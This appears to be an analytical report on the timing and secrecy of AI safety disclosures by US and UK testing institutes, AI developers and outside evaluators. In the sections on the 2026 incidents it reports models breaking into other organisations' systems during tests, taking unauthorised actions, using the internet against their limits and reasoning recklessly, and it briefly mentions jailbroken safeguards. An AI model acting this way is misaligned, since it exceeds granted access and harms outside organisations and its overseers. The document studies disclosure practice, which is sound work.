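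Readers need to know the framework's rules to interpret the government's silence about a model. The June order led observers to expect rules on confidentiality and nondisclosure. Silence after a review might be a bad sign if officials are free to publish their results, but it isn't evidence of whether the model is safe if the rules forbid them to publish.

Government tests have also affected product launches without the public's knowledge. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than people knew and occasionally delays them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A customer who notices a late launch cannot tell whether the developer was still improving the model or the NSA had found something dangerous.

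### Security, duplication or political control

If the June halt was meant to keep dangerous knowledge from attackers, CAISI should have withheld its methods but kept publishing summaries. It should also have been at least as careful with open Chinese models as with closed American ones, because people who download an open model can get around its safeguards. But CAISI told the public that the safeguards of both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did not stop the models from helping to develop cyberattacks. That information is more useful to an attacker than the same information about a model that a company controls and monitors.

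The Kimi K3 assessment also shows that CAISI can summarise American results while disclosing little about them. In a simulated attack on a company's network, the strongest American models completed an average of 28.5 of 32 steps, compared with 17 for Kimi K3. The assessment does not name those American models, although the GLM-5.2 assessment, published six days earlier, named two older ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

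This difference fits the narrower security argument that CAISI needs to protect information about the newest models. For the Kimi K3 comparison, the institutes tested American models with some safeguards switched off, and companies may stop providing such versions if unflattering results appear under their names. But leaving out the names protects a company's reputation as well as the public, and outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart.

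Duplication of work is a weaker explanation. People familiar with the matter told the *Journal* that some officials believed the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, but that is an objection to the order, not a reason to withhold results. Perhaps the White House wanted to keep two agencies from publishing conflicting findings on the same model. In that case, CAISI should have stopped its overlapping tests or resumed its reports once the agencies had divided the work. It continued testing, and NIST's list still has no new report on a particular American model.

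The agencies now seem to have divided the work. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency handle the classified tests, while NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which describes CAISI under its latest name, assigns the unit to lead unclassified evaluations of American and foreign systems. Unclassified results are usually the easiest to publish, and duplication can't explain why those on American models remain private.

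If political control explains why some results are withheld, the published reports should be the ones that help the administration or American companies. The record fits this fairly well, since CAISI names Chinese models and Lutnick used the 2025 results to promote the president's policy. But the AI Action Plan had publicly required CAISI to study Chinese models, so its choice of subject isn't evidence of a hidden motive.

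The missing results on propaganda are also hard to explain as political control, since an administration that wanted to make Chinese models look bad would have published them. The GLM-5.2 assessment wasn't simply flattering to the United States either. It found the model about as capable as an American one released only six months earlier. Lack of time or staff may explain the missing results, at least for Kimi K3. CAISI and its British partner released their assessment of that model a week after it came out, and ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted it.

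Security is a good reason to withhold details about the newest American models but a poor reason to withhold every summary. Political or commercial interests explain the missing summaries better, although no public document proves that they were the cause. A clearer test would come if an American company released an open model as capable as Kimi K3. The security risk would be much the same as for Kimi K3, so if CAISI published nothing about the American model, it would be very hard to believe that security was the reason.

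### The case for working closely with the White House

On 8 November, five days after the midterm elections, the Associated Press reported that officials at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials who did not want to be named. According to the version carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), critics worry that the White House could alter or tone down the unit's findings to please the technology industry.

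Others think the arrangement could bring the unit more prominence and perhaps more money. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, and has had no permanent director since Fall resigned. People in power may not read reports from a small unit without a leader, even if the reports are excellent.

There is a good argument for this kind of influence, because a finding prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. In June the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market, then worked with the company on their security before allowing them back. CAISI could not have forced a company to do that by publishing a report. A private warning that led to repairs would protect people better than a public report that companies ignored.

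But the White House can also use a close relationship to influence the unit, and an informal arrangement leaves little record of what the White House asked for. The Bureau of Labor Statistics guards against such influence by letting its commissioner see the employment figures only after staff have finished preparing them. CAISSI could similarly give the White House its finished results, with no right to change them, and publish a summary a fixed number of days later. The president's staff would still see the results first and could act on them.

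Britain's experience suggests that a testing unit can be close to political leaders and still publish. Its AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce set up in 2023 with £100 million. The taskforce's chair reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and the taskforce published regular progress reports. But these reports were mostly about hiring and plans, which are much easier for a government to release than bad news about a company's model.

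### Weaknesses in encryption

The security case for secrecy was much clearer in December 2026, when the public learned that AI had found weaknesses in encryption, the mathematics that keeps messages, bank transfers and medical records private. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster on this mathematics than expected. The administration and the companies had been talking privately since the summer. The companies had not broken the encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

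The administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The NSA also wanted any further research limited to a small team that would coordinate closely with it, according to Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. It is unclear whether every company agreed. Officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work.

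In early December the NSA publicly warned organisations to upgrade their encryption and told them how. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the discoveries posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

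This is roughly how a genuine security delay should work. The public received a summary and advice it could act on, and the dangerous details stayed secret. The government also asked the same of two competing companies, so it wasn't protecting one from embarrassment. As in coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the secrecy gives people time to make repairs. But no single vendor can repair the internet's encryption. Banks, hospitals and phone makers will replace their encryption at different speeds, so the details may have to stay secret for years.

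It is harder to say whether the public warning should have come sooner. Spies can record encrypted messages now and read them later if someone breaks the encryption, so an upgrade in December does not protect messages sent in August. The NSA could have recommended the newer standards months earlier without mentioning any discovery, since the US government had been encouraging organisations to adopt them for years because of quantum computers. But officials wanted to avoid panic, and VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning earlier than even the companies had expected.

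Secrecy did not prevent alarm. Faisal reports online rumours that Anthropic had broken RSA, a widely used form of encryption, and says a week of warnings unsettled cryptocurrency markets. Anyone who knew the real findings could have profited from those price swings, so the Federal Reserve's restrictions on trading before a rate decision would be worth copying here too.

The midterm elections took place during the months of private discussion. Nothing in the reporting suggests that anyone waited for them to pass, and the fear of theft would have been just as strong in a year without elections.

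The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), argued for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. This separates whether to publish a method of attack from whether to keep looking for weaknesses.

The joint statement supports Goldwasser. If two companies found weaknesses independently, a third could too, possibly in a country that would not warn anyone. A pause would then delay defenders more than attackers in learning about the weaknesses. A pause would make more sense if the main danger were theft, because spies cannot steal research that nobody has done. But restricting access to the results would deal with much of that danger without stopping the work, so the case for withholding details is considerably stronger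 than the case for a pause.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK institute publishes only some of its test results and leaves out sensitive material. Its first large set, in May 2024, covered five widely available language models, identified only by colours such as Red and Purple rather than by developer. The institute found that simple methods could defeat the safeguards of all five. CAISI could also publish summaries about American models without naming the developers.

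The institute, known as AISI, has been more open about models that anyone can download. In July 2026 it published results on the cyberattack skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it said it had chosen as candidates for the most capable open models in this area. It also announced that it would test Kimi K3 the same way once the model was available to download. Outsiders therefore knew a test was coming and would have noticed if no result had appeared.

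Testers do not need a developer's permission to download an open model, so they can publish bad results about it without losing access to the next one. This may partly explain the American pattern too, because the Chinese models in CAISI's reports are open and the leading American ones are closed. If so, CAISI's silence about American models may result as much from its dependence on companies as from White House pressure, which would still be a form of capture.

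For closed models, the public often learns about the institute's work from the developers. Much of the public account of its work on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, for example, came from OpenAI. CyberScoop reported that in 2025 OpenAI gave the institute unreleased versions of its safeguards, as well as models without safeguards, so that testers could look for ways to misuse the two products. A developer can also refuse, as Anthropic did in September 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

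The institute published its results on the five unnamed models on 20 May 2024, the day before an AI summit in Seoul. On 22 May Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, called a general election for 4 July. The pre-election period began on 25 May, so if the work had taken one more week, officials would have had to decide whether British guidance on election campaigns allowed them to publish it. They might reasonably have decided that it did, since the results did not concern any party and the test was unrelated to the election, but a cautious press office might still have waited until July.

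There seems to be no public record of whether the institute held back any results during the campaign. Soon after the next election, it could publish a list of everything it had postponed and the date each piece was ready. Voters would get the findings late, but they could judge whether the delay had mattered.

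## AI company findings around product launches and incidents

An AI company usually knows more about its new model than a government tester does, and it chooses the release date. It can publish safety findings before the release, the same day or weeks later. If something goes wrong during its own tests, people outside the company might not know unless it reports the problem. New laws and contracts with outside evaluators have begun to limit this freedom.

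### What a late report can still do

Very little safety information reaches the public before a launch. Occasionally an outside evaluator finishes in time. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is dated 26 June 2026, and OpenAI released the model in July. A company can also issue a warning itself. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, before the broad release of its Astra model, OpenAI said that Astra had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest cybersecurity abilities. A warning like this gives other organisations some time to prepare, but they cannot check it until the test results appear.

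Incident reports, long risk assessments and outside reviews tend to follow the launch-day system card by weeks or months.

A report published after a model's release cannot inform the decision to release it. The company may have had every result on launch day but not written them up, or it may have launched before finishing the tests, and outsiders cannot tell which from the timing alone. A late report can still be useful, because customers can stop using the model. The company can also add safeguards or withdraw the model if it runs on the company's own servers, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

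Outside reviews can also rely on evidence that exists only because a model has been released. On 12 March 2026, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, meaning harmful actions by the model that its developer did not intend. METR, which had seen an unredacted version of the report, agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That was reasonable evidence in March, but it was not available to anyone deciding in February whether to release the model.

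In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's systems during a test. The evidence was in Anthropic's records, but the company did not find it until August, after the launch. Even a system card published on time could not have included the incident, because Anthropic had not yet noticed it.

### Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, Google's name for a system card. A six-page card followed three weeks later, and a longer report seems to have appeared in late June. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 British lawmakers objected in an open letter, which the campaign group PauseAI published that August. At the 2024 Seoul summit, Google had promised to report its models' capabilities and risk assessments publicly, and to disclose whether outside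 organisations had taken part in testing. The lawmakers called the delay a "failure to honour" that promise and complained that the card had no substantive detail about outside tests.

Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute. Google had previously refused to confirm whether the institute had tested Gemini 2.5, and this reply confirmed that it had. Google did not explain why the public had to wait for the results.

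Google's better defence is that the March version was a "preview", and a full report on it could soon be out of date if the model changed. In May the company said a detailed technical report would come with the final version. But the public was already using the preview, and calling it that did not reduce any risks it had.

The lawmakers asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish safety reports on a set timetable. They also asked it to name every government agency and outside tester involved and to give the exact dates of the tests. Those dates would show whether a report was late because of delays in testing or in writing it.

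Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". A rule that only sets a publication date would have covered Google's delay, but not Meta's brief card or OpenAI's decision not to publish a report.

### Launch-day reports in 2026

Since 1 January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required developers of the most advanced models to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new one. Those developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not count a release as deployment if its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google could perhaps have used that exception for its preview, although this would be difficult to argue for a product open to the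 public.

The main developers now differ less in how soon they publish a card. In February 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published cards for GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, respectively, on the day they released each model. The law probably explains only part of this, since OpenAI and Anthropic usually published cards on release day before the law existed.

Longer reports still come out later. The first version of Anthropic's sabotage report that METR reviewed is dated 11 February, six days after Opus 4.6 came out, and METR's review followed a month later. Anthropic's August risk report covered its models as of 15 July. METR's review of the part about automated research came out on 5 November, just over 16 weeks after that July date.

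A company can publish a system card on time and still leave information out or fail to follow its own rules. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a complaint that OpenAI broke its safety commitments by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denies this. The dispute was about what the company had done before the launch, so publishing the card sooner would not have settled it.

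A card published on launch day also comes too late for outsiders to influence the launch. Publishing it a week earlier would give them a chance to object. Companies have some reason to resist this, because final tests may change the results and competitors would learn from an early card what is coming. In Ding's model of safety warnings, that kind of signal leads rivals to speed up. A company could reduce the problem by giving an outside evaluator the draft card before launch and publishing the evaluator's comments with the card.

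### The July 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. More cases followed in August and September. The table shows how long each case took to become public.

| Incident | When it happened | When someone noticed | When others were notified | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
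| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | 9–13 July | Hugging Face in the week of 13 July; OpenAI on 19–20 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 21 July | 16 July (by Hugging Face); 21 July (by OpenAI) |
| Three Anthropic incidents | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though one organisation could not be reached at first | 30 July |
| Models tested by the UK AI Security Institute | Tests began on 25 July | 28 July | The institute told OpenAI on 3 August | 4 August |
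| OpenAI models tested by the security company Irregular | Date not published | By 29 July | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | 4 August |
| A fourth Anthropic incident | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |

Hugging Face was the first to publish. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, said that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure earlier that week. The company did not yet know which model was responsible, but it had closed the weakness the system had used and reported the attack to law enforcement.

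OpenAI disclosed the incident quickly once it had linked the activity to Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, a security alert on 19 July led to an investigation, staff made the link the next day, and OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. But the same account says that in late May an internal team had seen agents communicating through an improvised message board and using the internet when they should not have. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant these observations were.

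OpenAI's delay was therefore either one day or about eight weeks, depending on when the count begins. A deadline that starts when a company "discovers" an incident has the same ambiguity. It also gives the company little incentive to make sure worrying observations reach the people who would have to report them.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) described its findings as preliminary. A week later, after reporting the flaw to the vendor, it named the affected third-party product and disclosed that its models had also used accounts on four other services. It also explained that the "pre-release model" in its first post was an internal prototype, not an upcoming product. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasts this short update with Hugging Face's 23-page report and notes that OpenAI had still not said when it realised its models were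 responsible.

Withholding the product's name was reasonable for security, and the delay was short. The missing date is harder to explain on security grounds, because attackers could not have done much with it. OpenAI may have wanted to check the date. On 29 July the company announced that METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, would publish their own findings, so readers knew to expect an outside report before anyone knew its conclusions. That report appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's.

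Anthropic, by contrast, disclosed incidents that apparently nobody else had noticed. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company says it began searching its records on Thursday 23 July, identified three incidents the next day and notified those affected the following Monday. It published on Thursday 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not detected the activity, so the public might never have found out if Anthropic had not disclosed it.

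### Whether one disclosure prompted another

Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident prompted the review that led to its own disclosure. The dates are consistent with this, since the review began two days after OpenAI's post.

Anthropic's findings may in turn have led to a disclosure by OpenAI. All of Anthropic's incidents took place in test environments built by Irregular. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI about an incident involving OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2026) disclosed it on 4 August and says Irregular had also reported related incidents involving other developers in the same test environment. OpenAI does not say what led Irregular to look for these incidents, but Anthropic's notification is the most likely explanation.

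It is less clear how far Hugging Face prompted OpenAI to act. Forlini cites a Reuters report that OpenAI realised its models were responsible only after Hugging Face went public. OpenAI says its own security alert started the investigation. Both accounts can be true, because the public post may have helped OpenAI's staff recognise whose systems their models had entered. The post also made it much riskier for OpenAI to stay silent, since Hugging Face and the authorities were already looking for whoever was responsible.

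Bad news can also cluster because companies release mediocre results they already hold, as in Acharya and colleagues' model. Anthropic says it had no such results until it looked for them. If it had already known about the April incidents, waiting for OpenAI to disclose first would have been strategic timing. The evidence that it didn't know comes mainly from Anthropic, but METR may be able to check. Its later agreement to investigate gives it access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents.

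The UK institute offers a useful comparison because it was reporting a failure in its own testing. It found 19 events in which models went beyond the limits of a test, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol, and published them a week after noticing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* confirms that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in the institute's tests. OpenAI learned of the events only one day before publication, which left it very little time to prepare a response.

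### The cost of publishing quickly

Anthropic corrected its July account within six weeks. It had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, meaning that the models had misunderstood their situation rather than behaved badly. It had also pointed out several differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, most of which made Anthropic look better. In a longer assessment on 9 September, Anthropic said the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It wrote that it should have avoided "such strong claims" about what its models believed, and attributed those claims partly to its wish to disclose the incidents promptly.

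Anthropic's quick first search, which used AI to scan about 141,000 test records, had also missed an incident. Anthropic found this fourth incident in August while gathering material for METR's investigation, which had not yet properly begun. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity.

Most of what Anthropic said in July about the three incidents, such as what happened and when, has not needed correction. Mainly the explanation changed. This suggests that a company need not wait until its work is complete before publishing anything. It could publish basic facts within days, say which records it has searched, and explain the causes in a later report. That would have spared Anthropic most of its embarrassment without making the affected organisations or the public wait until September.

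AI companies have no agreed rule about which incidents to publish. On 4 September, Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had made about 18,000 posts on a German wiki. OpenAI confirmed the incident and, according to *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026), said the AI community had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour that does not look like a traditional security incident. OpenAI promised a framework, and Anthropic said it was setting criteria for what it reports and when. Such criteria would be most convincing if the companies published them before the next incident, because outsiders could then check whether a company had followed them.

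### Legal deadlines for reporting incidents

Laws in California, New York and the European Union set deadlines for reporting certain AI incidents to the authorities. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so only the Californian and European duties are in force in December 2026.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, 24 hours, to a suitable authority | An anonymous annual summary, starting in 2027 |
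| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Annual reports from the office |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; from 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code of practice | Nothing automatically |

The European code sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. A company that signs it has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each deadline is counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused.

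These laws might not have required reports of the July incidents. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but the deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe and must not have occurred in a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue either way whether the Hugging Face incident qualified. SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and companies rarely publish how many they used, so outsiders can't easily tell which models it covers.

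The EU AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. That exemption might cover OpenAI's internal prototype, though the argument is weaker for the released models that were also involved. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, after both companies had made their disclosures.

If the code's five-day limit applied to Anthropic, the company had until 29 July to tell the AI Office about the incidents it identified on 24 July. It published on 30 July. But it could have met the legal deadline without ever telling the public. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the EU Act does not require the Commission or the company to publish them.

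A company may tell a regulator about a problem sooner, and in more detail, if the report is confidential and its competitors and attackers cannot read it. But other developers may then not learn to look for the same problem. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI's disclosure was public, and a confidential report to California would probably not have prompted that search. Regulators could fix much of this by warning other developers about the type of failure within a few days, without naming the company.

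Voters and legislators would still depend on the company for a full account. An annual summary that leaves out names and combines incidents would not give legislators the information they need about a particular model before a vote. An incident in January might not appear in the summary until a year later.

### Control over evaluators' reports

Contracts matter more than these laws for outside evaluators because they determine what an evaluator can publish and sometimes when. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the most generous so far, since it lets the company redact findings but not veto their publication. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights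 to publish.

Anthropic defends the arrangement by saying it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The evaluators see the unpublished material and report evidence and conclusions about the risks. Readers then have to trust METR rather than Anthropic, which is an improvement only if METR is free to disagree with the company.

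METR has disagreed with Anthropic's risk reports several times. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. On 20 October 2026, METR reviewed the part of the August report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Its best guess was that the risk had been low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. METR called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

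In the November review, METR again agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but it also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic therefore let an evaluator question whether the company had applied its own policy correctly, but the public could not read this until nearly four months after the date in question.

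METR's access also revealed differences between Anthropic's public and private accounts. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

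The public wording sounded more certain than the private version, though it was not false. An outsider with only the public report could not have known about the difference.

Redaction was more of a problem in the accompanying study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement where another expert might have disagreed.

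By comparison, METR reported in its spring study of four developers that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where noted. This difference does not prove that companies have become more secretive, because the two studies covered different subjects. The spring study was about whether AI agents might act against their developers, while the November one was about how fast a company was progressing, which competitors would want to know. "Narrow" redactions can remove most of the evidence when the subject itself is commercially valuable.

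OpenAI's terms affect timing more directly. In November 2026, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. An evaluator can refuse a delay, but may find that hard if it hopes to be invited back, particularly if OpenAI asks for only two weeks and those two weeks include a launch.

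A company's right to redact can also delay a report, even if the contract never mentions dates, because someone at the company has to read the draft first. The contract could allow ten working days, after which the evaluator would publish with any disputed passages temporarily removed. The evaluator could also state when it finished, when the company received the draft and whether the company asked for a delay. METR already discloses redactions, so adding these details would be a small step.

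Contracts can also create awkward publication dates by accident. Anthropic's agreement with METR to investigate the break-ins runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended if both agree. If the eight weeks started on 9 September, when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended on 4 November, the day after the US midterm elections. Readers might have found a report published that day suspicious, even though an ordinary contract would have determined the timing.

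### The refused UK test

A company has the most control over findings about its model when it can prevent the model from being tested. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to give the UK AI Security Institute its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before release. The *Financial Times* revealed this on 8 September, according to Muncaster. Liam Byrne, a member of parliament, said Britain could not lead on AI security if its institute could not test the most advanced models before release. Semafor reports fears in Britain that only the US government would review such models.

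Neither Muncaster nor Semafor gives Anthropic's reasons for the refusal. The institute's accident with Mythos 5 a few weeks earlier might have made the company reluctant to hand over a more capable model. If so, Anthropic could have asked for stricter test conditions and explained why. Pressure from the US government or a tight launch schedule might also explain the refusal, but there is no good evidence for either.

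On 9 September Anthropic announced its agreement with METR to investigate the earlier break-ins. The company had said on 30 July that it was already discussing a review with METR, so the agreement may not have been an attempt to answer the criticism, despite its timing. METR was going to examine past incidents, so its work did not replace the missing test, in which the UK institute would have examined a new model before customers could use it.

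Evaluators often worry that a company will withdraw their access if they report critical findings. Anthropic gave METR more access after METR criticised the company's February report, which suggests that a critical review need not end the relationship. The UK institute lost pre-release access to one model soon after it reported misbehaviour by another, but nobody has shown that the report caused the refusal.

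When a test never takes place, there is no redacted report to show readers that something is missing, and the public learned about this case from a newspaper. After each major launch, the institute could list the models it had asked to test and say whether it received them in time. It would not need a company's results to do that, but publishing the list might be risky, since the same companies decide whether it gets the next model.

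## AI warnings before votes, elections and share sales

AI companies and scientists issue broad warnings about where the technology is heading, as well as test results and incident reports. When a warning appears shortly before a vote, an election or a share sale, critics often suspect that the people behind it want something other than safety. This section uses four episodes between 2024 and 2026 to test that suspicion and to ask whether warnings released at such moments change anyone's decisions.

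### Expert letters on California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and, from 2026, hire outside auditors every year.

On 7 August, three weeks before the state Assembly voted, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to legislative leaders in support of the bill. They considered it the minimum needed for effective regulation. On 9 September, when the bill was awaiting Governor Gavin Newsom's decision, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged him to sign it.

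Neither letter reported a new finding. They were more like very short expert risk assessments, so the signatories had no test result to publish earlier or hold back. They did time the letters to influence a decision, but that is clear to anyone who reads an open letter to a legislature. Opponents did the same. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, published an article against the bill on 6 August, and OpenAI wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, on 21 August.

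Accusations about motive focused more on Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, than on the signatories. The center's lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill, and Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems and that critics said would profit from compulsory audits. Hendrycks gave up his shares and challenged investors who opposed the bill to show that their own motives were pure. The challenge was fair, since Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm campaigning against the bill, had invested in Li's new company.

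The legislature passed SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on transparency and incident reporting.

A letter from Anthropic did change the text of SB 1047. In July 2024 the company asked Wiener to weaken several provisions, and in August he dropped the plan for a new regulator and limited the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred.

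### Anthropic's report on cyber-espionage

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic published a report on what it described as the first cyber-espionage campaign run mostly by AI. The company said a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations and had got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work.

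Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, investigated it for about ten days, and reported it publicly roughly two months after the discovery. By then politicians were again arguing about whether the federal government should override state AI laws. The Senate had rejected a ban on such laws by 99 votes to 1 in July. Within a week of the report, House Republican leaders were discussing whether to add a ban to the annual defence bill, and President Trump was calling for a single federal standard.

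Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, responded to the report by demanding regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy on X that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture". LeCun said they were using dubious studies to scare everyone so that regulation would wipe out open-source models.

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had made a similar accusation against Anthropic in October. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company supported exemptions for small developers and that start-ups were among its most important customers.

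The report was not well suited to the purpose LeCun described. The attackers had used a closed model, to which Anthropic controls access, and the report recommended better safeguards and more sharing of threat information but no limits on open models. Someone could still use it to argue that open models are more dangerous, because their developers cannot ban an attacker. LeCun had a stake in that argument too, since Meta had built its AI strategy around open models.

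LeCun's doubts about the evidence were better founded. Security researchers complained that Anthropic had left out the technical traces that others would need to check its account or look for the same attackers. The day after publishing that account, the company also had to correct an exaggerated figure for the attack's speed. But its central claim became easier to believe in 2026, when models broke into other organisations' systems during tests without an attacker directing them.

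In early December House leaders left the ban out of the defence bill. On 11 December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### The slowdown papers and the share filings

In the first ten days of June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each called for a way to slow AI development and took a formal step towards selling shares to the public. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* sets out the sequence. Anthropic submitted confidential share-sale documents to the US financial regulator on 1 June. That week it published *When AI builds itself*, in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark called for a coordinated "slowdown or pause" across countries.

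On 8 June OpenAI submitted its own documents, and chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published *Built to benefit everyone: our plan*, which proposed an international organisation with the power to slow the most advanced work. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model up to then. The next day Amodei published an essay calling for binding regulation.

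OpenAI and Anthropic were both worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors with little human involvement. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* reports that Anthropic thought this was plausible but uncertain, while OpenAI predicted it would happen by March 2028 and treated it as a goal.

Investors had yet to decide whether to buy the shares, and at what price. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI, said the talk of a slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing" meant to calm a public backlash. (An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first public sale of shares.) Activists from the Stop AI movement dismissed the commitments as empty words. Neither company answered The Next Web's questions about the tension between its warnings and its new models.

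It is unclear whether such a warning helps to sell shares. A coordinated pause would hurt a company that needs to grow, but a warning can advertise the product. Anthropic disclosed that by May its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its own systems. Some readers could take this as evidence that people were losing control of the work, while an investor could see it as evidence that the product was extremely good.

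OpenAI did not invent its proposal for the share sale, since it had suggested a similar body, modelled on the UN's nuclear watchdog, in 2023. It could still have picked that Monday with the sale in mind, and judged by date alone, its proposal looks more suspicious than Anthropic's paper. Anthropic had just raised $65 billion from private investors, so it was not short of money when it published.

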